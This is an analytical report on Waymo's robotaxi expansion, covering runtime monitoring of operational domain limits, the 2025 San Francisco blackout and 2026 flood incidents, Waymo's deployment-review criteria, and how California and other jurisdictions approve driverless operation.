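In May 2026, Waymo announced its growth to over 1,400 square miles. It was then serving 11 cities and preparing for visitors to the football World Cup. On 27 October it announced nearly 250 more square miles, to open within a week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). This addition is more than four times the size of the San Francisco service area in August 2024. The San Diego area grew by 80 percent (The Korea Daily, 2026, *Waymo San Diego*).

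City counts can exaggerate progress, because each new service starts small. Denver's first area was 60 square miles, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026). Critics often point out that the cars serve only parts of each city, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) noted. Waymo replies that it chooses the areas where people most want to go.

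The time between the first driverless rides for selected members of the public and a service open to everyone has fallen sharply:

| City | Selected riders | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | Summer 2019 | From October 2020 | Over a year |
| San Francisco | December 2022 | June 2024 | 18 months |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | October 2026 | About 8 months |
| Houston | February 2026 | August 2026 | About 6 months |
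| Dallas | February 2026 | August 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Nashville | April 2026 | June 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| San Diego, Tampa | September 2026 | October 2026 | 6 weeks |

Preparing a city for driverless operation still takes most of a year. Waymo's cars had been in Denver for ten months when Metzger (2026) reported in *No-mo drivers* that driverless rides were still weeks away, and San Diego took about eight months to reach the same point. Much of the growth therefore comes from preparing many cities at once and admitting customers faster at the end.

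Waymo attributes its faster openings to its technology and its operating routine. In each new city it compares the system's driving with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and retrains the system where necessary. It reports finding fewer peculiarities each time. Detailed maps also give it a head start on validation. This explanation is plausible, but Waymo has not published the number of peculiarities it found in each city, so outsiders can't check the trend. A larger fleet and experienced staff would also speed up openings, even if the driving system had stopped improving.

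The choice of cities matters too. Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa have mild winters, so Waymo could open them without first getting its cars to drive reliably in snow. The company announced San Diego and Detroit together in 2025. By mid-October 2026, San Diego was open to everyone, while Waymo had only just begun driverless testing in Detroit. Waymo may have had other reasons for putting San Diego first, but the difference is what one would expect if cities with familiar conditions are quicker to add than cities with a new hazard.

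## Noticing the edge of the domain and stopping safely

A limit on rain or snow protects people only if the car, or someone monitoring the fleet, notices when the weather exceeds it. A *domain exit* is the moment when actual conditions stop matching the domain, whether or not the system notices. Some exits happen because the car moves, for example onto a street outside the map, and software can prevent almost all of these. When the weather causes the exit, the car can't prevent it and has to detect it and respond.

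### From the route to the kerb

The specification for a car in the hypothetical riverside district permits rain up to 7.6 mm an hour and forbids standing water. Before each trip, the route planner removes every street that is outside the geofence or that the company has closed for the day, then looks for a route through the rest. This keeps the car away from restrictions already marked on the map, but not from a street that flooded five minutes ago.

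The car judges the weather and the road surface by combining indirect signs, such as drops on the sensor covers, laser reflections from rain in the air, slipping wheels, data from a weather service and reports from other cars. Any of these can mislead, as when spray from a lorry looks like heavy rain.

The system then compares its estimates with the specification. Suppose successive estimates of the rain are 7.4, 7.8, 7.5 and 7.9 mm an hour. A car that checked each one against the limit would leave its domain, re-enter it and leave again. Engineers can avoid this by averaging over several minutes and by setting a stricter limit for return, such as ten minutes below 6 mm an hour. However, averaging makes the car slower to detect a sudden downpour.

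Once the system detects that the car has left its domain, it can slow down, reroute or request remote advice. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, and may bring the car back inside its domain if that domain permits heavier rain at lower speeds. Rerouting works if the trouble is local. Remote advice is useful when the sensors capture the scene but the software can't interpret it, though it requires a working connection and an available member of staff.

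If none of these is enough, the car performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, the drive that takes it to a minimal risk condition. A parking space is usually the best place to stop and the car's own lane usually the worst, but a car with a failing power supply may not get further than its lane. "Minimal" means the lowest risk among the stops the car can still reach, and that risk may still be high.

### Missed exits and false alarms

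The *runtime monitor*, the software that detects when the car leaves its domain, can miss an exit and let the car keep driving, or raise a false alarm and interrupt a car that is still inside its domain. Making the monitor more sensitive reduces missed exits but increases false alarms.

Suppose a fleet drives for a million minutes, mostly in good weather, and is outside its domain for one minute in every 10,000. The monitor checks once a minute, detects 95 percent of the minutes outside the domain, and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 minutes inside it. These rates are invented, and the results in the table are rounded.

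| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the domain | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,095 | 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 9 percent of the alarms are real, even though the monitor is right 99.9 percent of the time inside the domain. In general, if *p* is the share of time outside the domain, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

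share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When exits are much rarer than false alarms, most alarms are false no matter how good the detection is. Even if *d* were 100 percent in this example, only about 9 percent of alarms would be real.

At these rates, a fleet of 800 cars would raise 48 false alarms an hour. A less sensitive setting might reduce that to about five, but if it detected only 80 percent of exits, it would miss 20 of the exits in the table instead of 5. Since a missed exit can kill someone and a false alarm usually causes a delay of a few minutes, it makes sense to keep the monitor sensitive and the first response mild. The car can slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm persists or other sensors confirm it.

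If the cars spend one minute in five outside their domain during a storm, over 99 percent of the same monitor's alarms are real, so a company should take an alarm more seriously when the forecast is bad. But about 150 of the 800 cars would then be raising an alarm at any moment, and a response that relies on human help may no longer be available to every car.

The example is also generous in assuming a single detection rate, which could be close to zero for a condition that nobody foresaw.

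### Adding the weather to a confidence estimate

A monitor that checks each limit separately doesn't account for how conditions combine or how well the car's perception is working. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, July 2025) proposes a graded score instead. Its example is automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car finds a space by itself, using a neural network to detect pedestrians and other obstacles.

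Methods for estimating a network's uncertainty already exist. The one they use, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same input with different random parts switched off. If the outputs vary widely, its uncertainty is high. But a network can be consistently wrong. In thick fog, it might output an empty path every time because the pedestrian isn't visible.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore add the operating conditions to the estimate. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its possible causes to measurable conditions, including rain, fog, light, the sun's angle and the car's speed. They then convert this tree of causes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and add the neural network's uncertainty and the coverage of its training and test data. When the sensors detect rain, the program updates the probability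 that the obstacle detector is working correctly and calculates how uncertain that probability is.

With a score like this, a car could slow down in light fog at dusk even though neither the fog nor the light has crossed its own limit. But the system is a proof of concept, and its initial probabilities come from experts. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use a program to refine the domain's limits from simulated runs, and some of the results are odd. For the same light, fog and sun, one rule puts a car outside its domain above about 44 km/h, while another puts it inside above about 57 km/h unless the rain is too heavy. Driving faster presumably doesn't make the car safer, so engineers would need to check such rules before using them.

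The score also needs a threshold for action, which brings back the choice between missed exits and false alarms.

### Getting moving again

Engineers and regulators have thought more about how a car reaches a minimal risk condition than about how it leaves one. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, August 2026) examines how privately owned cars leave that condition. It lists nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including failed hardware, lost radio contact, flash ice and unforeseen combinations of events.

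The reason a car stopped determines what would make it safe to continue. A car that stopped for rain may be able to continue once the rain ends, but one with a broken sensor needs a repair. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. An ISO standard requires human involvement before the car resumes. Neither sets out in detail how to get the car back into traffic.

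A remote operator has three main options: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or move it a short way to a better place. If the car has stopped in a motorway lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it. But the connection could drop halfway, the faulty car could swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who had taken it for a stationary obstacle could be surprised when it moves. The operator may have been idle until the call came, and has to judge the situation mainly from the data the stranded car can still send.

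Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons with small groups of experts, asking yes-or-no questions about what could happen next. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or its own design limits. They take this as a reason to consider continuous monitoring from outside the car. They assigned no probabilities, so the exercise doesn't show how often each outcome would occur.

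Their most useful proposal is that a road should perhaps be outside the domain if a car could drive along it but could not stop there at an acceptable risk. A narrow bridge without a shoulder might fail that test even if the car crossed it perfectly every day.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymos were standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

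The cars' rule was to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote employee first, a precaution from the early years of the service. This had worked during smaller power cuts. This time the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions that were already jammed.

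Reports often give the wrong number of cars involved. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 robotaxis that could not move for two minutes or more, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, also counts over 1,500 stalled vehicles. But Waymo's filing with the state lists 1,593 *stoppages*, and a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. If both figures are right, each car stopped about twice on average.

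The consequences were serious even with the lower number. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 62 times, according to Waymo, or 63 according to SFCTA. Waymo's roadside teams and tow trucks handled most of these retrievals, but first responders moved two of the cars.

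Waymo did not pause the service immediately. Its staff told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves.

Arguably the cars had not left their domain, since the broad wording Waymo filed presumably covers dark junctions and the cars could usually cross them. The supply of remote help failed, and a car can't detect that from the street. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the load on staff but also removes some human checks, and it applies only to power cuts.

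### The flood of November 2026

Eleven months later, on the morning of 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports Waymo's statement that it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service.

At about 10:20 a.m., water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that a Waymo still on the road stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few open lanes. Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

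A passenger's car stopped at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, where rain was pouring across the junction. She spoke to three Waymo specialists, who took half an hour to move the car into the right-hand lane. Around the time of the Oak Street incident, another passenger posted that his trip from North Beach to Mission Bay had already lasted an hour and a half. His car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach support, he guessed because too many people were calling at once. The Machine Record also lists a disabled Waymo at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

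Waymo suspended the service at around 11 a.m. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that the app showed a notice shortly afterwards giving the weather as the reason, and that the pause covered the whole Bay Area service, from San Francisco to the South Bay. Barmann reports that the suspension lasted for the rest of the day.

A car that can't measure the depth of the water ahead has good reason to stop at the edge. Floodwater in part of the Mission District was about three feet deep, and firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars elsewhere in the city. But on Oak Street, stopping protected the Waymo and pushed other drivers into deeper water.

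The trip to Mission Bay shows a different weakness. The car apparently dealt with each flooded street as it reached it, then carried on towards the next. Its ten decisions were each reasonable locally, but together they made for a bad journey, because the flooding extended across the city and it would have been better to end the trip somewhere dry. Only someone who could see the whole fleet and the forecast could easily have made that decision. Reducing the fleet left fewer cars to get stuck but didn't help those still on the road.

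### When the whole fleet stops

Suppose 800 cars each stand still for one minute in every 1,000, at unrelated times. On average, fewer than one is standing at any moment, and the chance of finding ten or more at once is roughly one in 70 million. A tow truck and a few remote staff can cope with that. In a storm or power cut, the times are no longer unrelated. The cars run the same software and meet the same condition, so they tend to react the same way within the same hour.

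Remote help then runs out. At the time of the March hearing, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for roughly 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose all 70 are free to help 800 cars in a blackout, and that each car needs a one-minute confirmation after every eight minutes of driving (these timings are invented). With unlimited staff, about 90 cars would be stopped at any moment, waiting for an answer. But 70 assistants can release only 70 cars a minute, which keeps 560 cars moving and leaves 240 stopped. If each confirmation takes two minutes because the scenes are confusing, 280 cars are moving and 520 are stopped.

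Kröger and Brettin note that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet to stop. In a dense city, the first few cars may find a free kerb and later ones may have to stop in a lane. The resulting jam delays the tow trucks that would clear it, along with ambulances and fire engines. Human drivers also get stuck in floods and blackouts, but they don't all wait for the same small group of people to answer, and a police officer can wave them on.

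Judging the safety of each stop separately therefore misses much of the harm. A company could extend Kröger and Brettin's proposal about roads to whole fleets by putting no more cars in a district than could park or get remote help there if they all stopped at once. This limit would fall as a storm approached. Applying the lower limit all year would restrict service on ordinary days, so even an imprecise forecast is useful.

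City officials want more control over where the cars go in an emergency. At the hearing, the fire and emergency departments recommended feeding their "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software, and Waymo's representative would not commit to it. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. A quick answer doesn't help much if the operator can't move the car, and the fire department told KQED that this sometimes happens.

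Waymo paused service before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that on 22 November the company announced a pause in its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. the following day, citing forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. The city had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so an unnecessary pause would have inconvenienced fewer people than usual. Waymo gave up some rides that its cars could probably have completed, but no passenger would be on board when the streets flooded.

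## Approving driverless operation in a new domain

In California, a paid driverless service can operate in a new place or in new weather only if the company, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) all agree that the car is ready. Each relies on different evidence, and the company has far more of it than either agency.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Nobody can show that a car will never crash, so engineers and regulators use a weaker criterion, the *absence of unreasonable risk*. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety this way. It calls a risk unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This judgment applies to the *residual risk*, which is what remains after all safety measures are in place.

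This definition doesn't specify who makes the judgement or how much risk is too much. California's DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death, but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the state's rules never define "unreasonable risk". The vagueness is somewhat useful because the risk people accept may change as the technology improves, but it means each company has to work out its own test.

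In a new domain, that test has to rely on prediction. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the estimates a company makes before deployment, using simulation, closed courses and public-road testing, and the record it collects afterwards. The company can check its estimates against that record only once the cars are carrying people.

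### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and eight coauthors, all at Waymo, set out the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a release is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company conducts this review before releasing safety-relevant software updates, entering a new area or introducing a new type of vehicle.

Some criteria depend on what the paper calls the *context*: the vehicle and its configuration, the domain, the places where the cars will drive, and the size of the deployment. The table sorts the criteria into three groups, and its last column shows what depends on context, according to the paper.

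| Group | Criterion | What reviewers want to know | What varies with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Have engineers traced hazards to their causes and dealt with those above the risk target? | The kinds of analysis |
| Engineering | Cybersecurity | How easily could an attacker get in, and how bad would the result be? | Nothing stated |
| Engineering | Verification and validation | Does the system meet each written requirement, and how risky are any failures? | The type and number of requirements |
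| Driving | Collision avoidance | How well does it respond when another road user causes a conflict? | Nothing stated |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | How does its expected crash rate compare with that of human drivers, at each level of severity? | The assessment of residual risk |
| Driving | Impeded progress | How often will cars stop improperly, get stranded or slow down? | The target rates |
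| Driving | Rules of the road | Does it obey the traffic rules that apply? | Nothing stated |
| Driving | Vulnerable road users | How does it behave close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists? | The targets |
| Driving | High severity | How does it perform in situations likely to cause serious injury? | The behaviour required in key situations |
| Problems | Conservative severity estimates | What is the worst plausible result of each bug? | The severity estimates |
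| Problems | Risk management | Which risks are still above "very low", and are staff resolving them on time? | The scale for rating risks |
| Problems | Field safety | Can staff spot new hazards on the road and suspend the service if necessary? | Nothing stated |

Two of the driving criteria use a human benchmark, in different ways. For collision avoidance, engineers test the system in conflicts that another road user starts, and compare its outcomes with those of a model driver. Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a driver who is sober and watching the hazard. A scenario counts in the system's favour if the system avoids a crash that the model driver would have had, or has a milder one. The pass mark applies to a group of similar scenarios, so the system can do worse than the model in some of them and still pass. The separate check on high-severity situations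 is therefore important, because a good average could hide a few very bad outcomes.

Predicted collision risk is a rate per million miles. Waymo calculates it from crashes and near misses in testing and past operations, including crashes that happened only in simulation, and compares it with a rate for human drivers. Reviewers also consider how certain the difference is and whether the new release does worse than earlier ones.

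Several criteria concern the company's procedures more than the car's driving. For example, a release could fall short on risk management because staff were too slow to resolve known problems, even if the car drove well in every test.

### A new place, new weather or a bigger fleet

If a company moves its driverless cars from a suburb to a city centre, they will meet many more pedestrians, so reviewers need different targets for vulnerable road users. Reviewers also need a different human benchmark, because comparing the cars' downtown crashes with those of suburban drivers would make the system look worse than it is. The paper's discussion of the rules of the road doesn't mention context, but a new city or state can have different traffic laws, and engineers have to turn each law into something testable.

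Adding dense fog on the same streets mainly affects other criteria. Engineers have to consider new causes of failure, such as a pedestrian whom the cameras can't see, and write and test requirements for them. The worst plausible result of an existing bug may also change. A fault that delays braking by half a second might be minor in clear weather but dangerous when the car sees a hazard late.

At the same failure rate, a larger fleet has more failures. Favarò and colleagues mention the planned scale under both predicted collision risk and impeded progress. Suppose one car gets stranded for every 50,000 miles driven. A fleet driving 10,000 miles a week would have one stranded car every five weeks, which few people would notice. A fleet driving a million miles a week would have 20 every week, and a city might reasonably object. The target failure rate therefore has to fall as the fleet grows.

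Fleet size should arguably matter for cybersecurity too, because a larger fleet is a more attractive target and a successful attack could affect more cars at once.

### Who decides inside Waymo

Each evaluation method has an owner, who reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides.

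The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them for a release that has just missed them. But the criteria have no fixed order of priority, and failing one seldom decides the outcome by itself. The final decision is a judgement about the evidence as a whole, although Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked whole deployments.

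Approval is usually more than a yes-or-no decision, because the board can also limit how the company uses the release. It can exclude a condition, such as denser fog, if confidence in the system's performance there is low. It can have the company roll out the software to the fleet in stages, with extra monitoring at first. It can also cap the total miles and decide how to divide them among cities. For example, it can allow fewer miles in a city where the rain is heavier or less predictable than in another, even if the rain in both is within the domain's limits.

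A cap on miles protects people even if the prediction was wrong. Suppose serious crashes turn out to be five times as frequent as the company expected. If the company discovers this after 100,000 miles instead of a million, it will have caused about a tenth as many serious crashes.

Waymo also maintains a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In it, Waymo argues that each of the twelve criteria is reasonable and that the company's methods can measure it. The specialists who write the safety case did not develop those methods, and another reviewer checks their work for bias. This separation should catch some mistakes, although everyone involved works for Waymo.

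### What an outsider can't check

Favarò and colleagues deliberately leave out targets and numerical benchmarks. They argue that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but first have to settle which measures to use. They point to other Waymo publications that explain how the company sets some of its targets.

This argument has some merit, because two companies might define a near miss differently, which would make comparing their published targets meaningless. But if the targets aren't published, two companies could adopt the same twelve criteria, set targets that differ by a factor of ten, and both truthfully report that they had passed.

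Outsiders also can't tell whether Waymo applied the same standard in San Diego as in Phoenix, whether it has relaxed a target over time, or how narrowly a release passed. They can study the company's crash record, but that shows only how the cars performed, not whether the review predicted that performance. If Waymo published its expected crash and stranding rates before opening in a city, anyone could compare them with the results a year later. A run of accurate predictions would give people in the next city good evidence that the review works.

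### Two approvals in California

In California, a manufacturer has to tell the DMV which domain it designed its vehicles for, and get the DMV's approval again before expanding the area. The CPUC requires a valid DMV permit and then reviews the company's *passenger safety plan*, which is not a test of how well the car drives. The plan covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach support staff, what happens if someone outside the car is hostile, and whether the safety measures work for disabled passengers.

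The CPUC's commissioners must decide on a company's first application. After that, the company files a revised plan whenever it makes a change that would materially affect the old one, and staff can approve the revised plan if it complies with rules the commissioners have already set. Huneycutt, who signed the August 2026 approval for the CPUC, gives the dates of all four of Waymo's requests.

| Territory | DMV approval | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC approval | Wait at the CPUC |
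|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the filing | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 8 months |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 6 weeks |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | Nearly 8 weeks |
| The wider Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 6½ months |

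The last request, which also covered the Ojai, drew 29 responses in support and two protests, both from San Diego. Supporters included Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California. In one protest, the Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, feared that stalled Waymos would block streets and trolley tracks, and cited the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that cities and counties should have a say in whether such services come to them. The system's taxicab advisory committee filed the other protest, out of concern for jobs and small businesses.

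In its reply of 24 February, Waymo (2026) argued that neither protest disputed that its passenger safety plan was adequate. It also pointed out that the CPUC had already considered local control. San Francisco had proposed limiting deployment to pilot tests run with local authorities, and the commission had refused, objecting to a "patchwork of local regulations" and to giving cities a veto.

The CPUC suspended the request for further review. On 1 May its staff asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later, and the commission received only letters of support during a shortened second protest period. Staff approved the plan on 14 August and rejected both protests as outside the scope of the review. They held that the DMV was responsible for deciding whether the cars could operate safely on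 the roads, and that local control and competition with taxis belonged in the commission's general rulemaking.

As a result, the transit system's concern about its trolleys did not get proper consideration. The DMV had approved the domain two months before the CPUC's protest period began, and the CPUC's staff had no authority to reconsider that approval. Staff asked about disruptions, but mainly about how they affected the driverless cars' riders, whereas the transit system was worried about passengers on its own buses and trolleys.

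Local governments had raised similar complaints before. When Waymo sought to expand in 2024, San Mateo County's attorney objected that the CPUC's "quick and simplified" process couldn't produce enough evidence about the likely effects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is cleared to launch robotaxi service in Los Angeles* (2024). The commissioners upheld the approval that June. The following year's expansion drew no protests, according to the CPUC's approval letter (2025).

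San Francisco's earlier protest was about gradual expansion. In *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), the city's transport agency, SFMTA, objected to Waymo's request to operate throughout San Francisco at all hours with no limit on the number of cars. City agencies complained of a "lack of incrementalism", but the CPUC ruled that this wasn't a proper ground for protest.

California largely lets the company decide how fast to expand within an approved domain. The 2026 approval added many cities at once, including Oakland, Berkeley, Sacramento, Long Beach, Anaheim and Chula Vista. Maxwell reported that Waymo chose to start with San Diego and continue validating its system in Sacramento. So the decision that matters most to someone in Oakland is one that Waymo's Safety Board has yet to make and will make in private.

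### The DMV's new rules

On 28 April 2026, while Waymo's request was still with the CPUC, the DMV adopted stricter rules. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), new entrants must test with a safety driver, then test without a driver, before deploying commercially. A company with ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage. The earlier rules, under which the DMV had approved Waymo's November expansion, did not require this progression.

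A company must now also submit a safety case with evidence on at least 14 areas, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to examine it. Covington contrasts this with the approach of the federal government, which invites voluntary safety reports but neither approves nor comments on them.

A company that already has a permit must have it modified for any of seven kinds of change, including a change in the days of operation. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the text of the new rules, requires the company to update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". Waymo's whole fleet covers that distance in about an hour, so the safety case is now the harder requirement for Waymo to meet. The mileage requirement is more demanding for a small company.

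The company must also certify that it designed its vehicles so they cannot drive themselves outside the domain. This is easier to certify for a boundary on a map than for weather, so the rules also require the company to explain how the car identifies bad weather and what it does when conditions are outside the domain.

Local authorities are entitled to written notice of the domain, the roads, the hours and the starting date, but they can't refuse permission. Their emergency officials can now send a company an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and within two minutes the company must direct its cars to leave it or stay out. This would have helped San Francisco's firefighters during the power cut, at least with cars that could still move.

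### Who draws the boundary elsewhere

In California, the company proposes the boundary, and the DMV accepts or rejects it. Other legal systems also have companies propose the boundary, but they divide the approval differently.

| Regime | Who approves the vehicle | Who approves where it drives | Local say over taxi services |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The DMV | The DMV | Notice only |
| European Union | A national type-approval authority | Each member state, under its own rules | Depends on the country |
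| Germany | The federal motor transport authority | Usually a state authority | Depends on the state's procedure |
| Great Britain | The transport secretary | The transport secretary, in the same authorisation | The taxi licensing authority must consent |

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets technical requirements for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area or car park, or on a predefined route. The manufacturer describes the domain, and the approval authority checks the vehicle against that description. But the regulation doesn't oblige member states to designate such areas, and each country controls its own traffic rules, so a manufacturer can have an approved vehicle and nowhere to use it.

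Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires separate approvals for the vehicle and the area where it operates. The manufacturer needs an operating permit for the vehicle, and the vehicle's keeper then applies for approval of a defined operating area. An authority that knows the local roads can therefore reject an area without disputing the quality of the car. But a company expanding across the country may have to apply for approval many times.

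Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself. The Act is also more specific than California's rules about the level of safety required, since the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". A company that wants to run a service resembling a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which is roughly the kind of power San Diego's transit system was asking for. The British government planned to make passenger permits available from spring 2026 and to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027.

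International rules are converging on the evidence that a manufacturer must provide. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reported that manufacturers will need audited safety management, credible testing and structured evidence that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and will have to monitor their vehicles in service. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Such rules apply to the vehicle, so countries will still decide where it may drive.

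### Marking one's own exam

In all these systems, the developer describes the domain in which the authorities judge its vehicle. A company could therefore leave out the conditions its system handles badly, win approval easily, and present that approval as proof that the system is safe.

The developer has to define the domain, because only its engineers know which conditions they designed the system for. A regulator could set a smaller domain, but it couldn't sensibly set a larger one. The developer also loses something by leaving out difficult conditions, since its cars are then not allowed to drive in them. A narrow domain is a reason for confidence if the company respects its boundary, and gradual expansion depends on companies being willing to start with one.

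This addresses domains that are too narrow, but a domain can also be too wide or too vague. A regulator that approves a domain as wide as Waymo's, which includes all rain and fog, approves conditions that vary greatly in difficulty, and good average performance could hide poor performance in the worst of them. A very broad domain sounds demanding, but it helps the company seeking approval if most of the testing takes place in easy conditions.

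The developer also chooses much of the evidence, and in Waymo's internal review it sets the targets too. California's new rules give the DMV some ability to challenge developers, since it can request more information and consult its own experts. The DMV can also restrict a company's domain, fleet or hours after approval, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). These powers help only if the department has enough expertise to know what to ask for.

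A regulator could go further by letting the company draw the domain's boundary but choosing some of the test conditions inside it, without telling the company in advance. If the written domain includes all fog, the regulator could ask for results in the densest fog on record in the area. A company that didn't want to take that test could write a narrower domain.

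## How much past driving proves about a wider domain

A company that wants to expand to freeways or a new city usually cites the miles its cars have already driven. Those miles can prove a good deal about the roads they covered, but a few short calculations show how much less they prove about other roads.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a driverless car has the same probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. The probability of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

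To claim with 95 percent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a company needs a record so long that cars with the human death rate would have only a 5 percent chance of matching it:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

With *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, *n* is about 275 million miles. The figure comes from a widely cited RAND Corporation study. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses that study as its point of comparison.

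The approximation works for any rare event. After *n* miles without one, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*.

The 275 million miles must be free of deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if another driver caused it. Small improvements are even harder to prove. RAND estimates that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, and 43 deaths would be expected over that distance.

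At 4 million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, and its driverless total has presumably passed that mark since June 2026. But the calculation behind that figure assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same, and Waymo's total spans several years of software updates and expansion. Waymo's published comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries, so the headline figures don't show how many people died.

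### Starting with some confidence

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it drove its first mile. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. An assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible rate, and with so few deaths to learn from, an arbitrary choice of prior could determine the answer.

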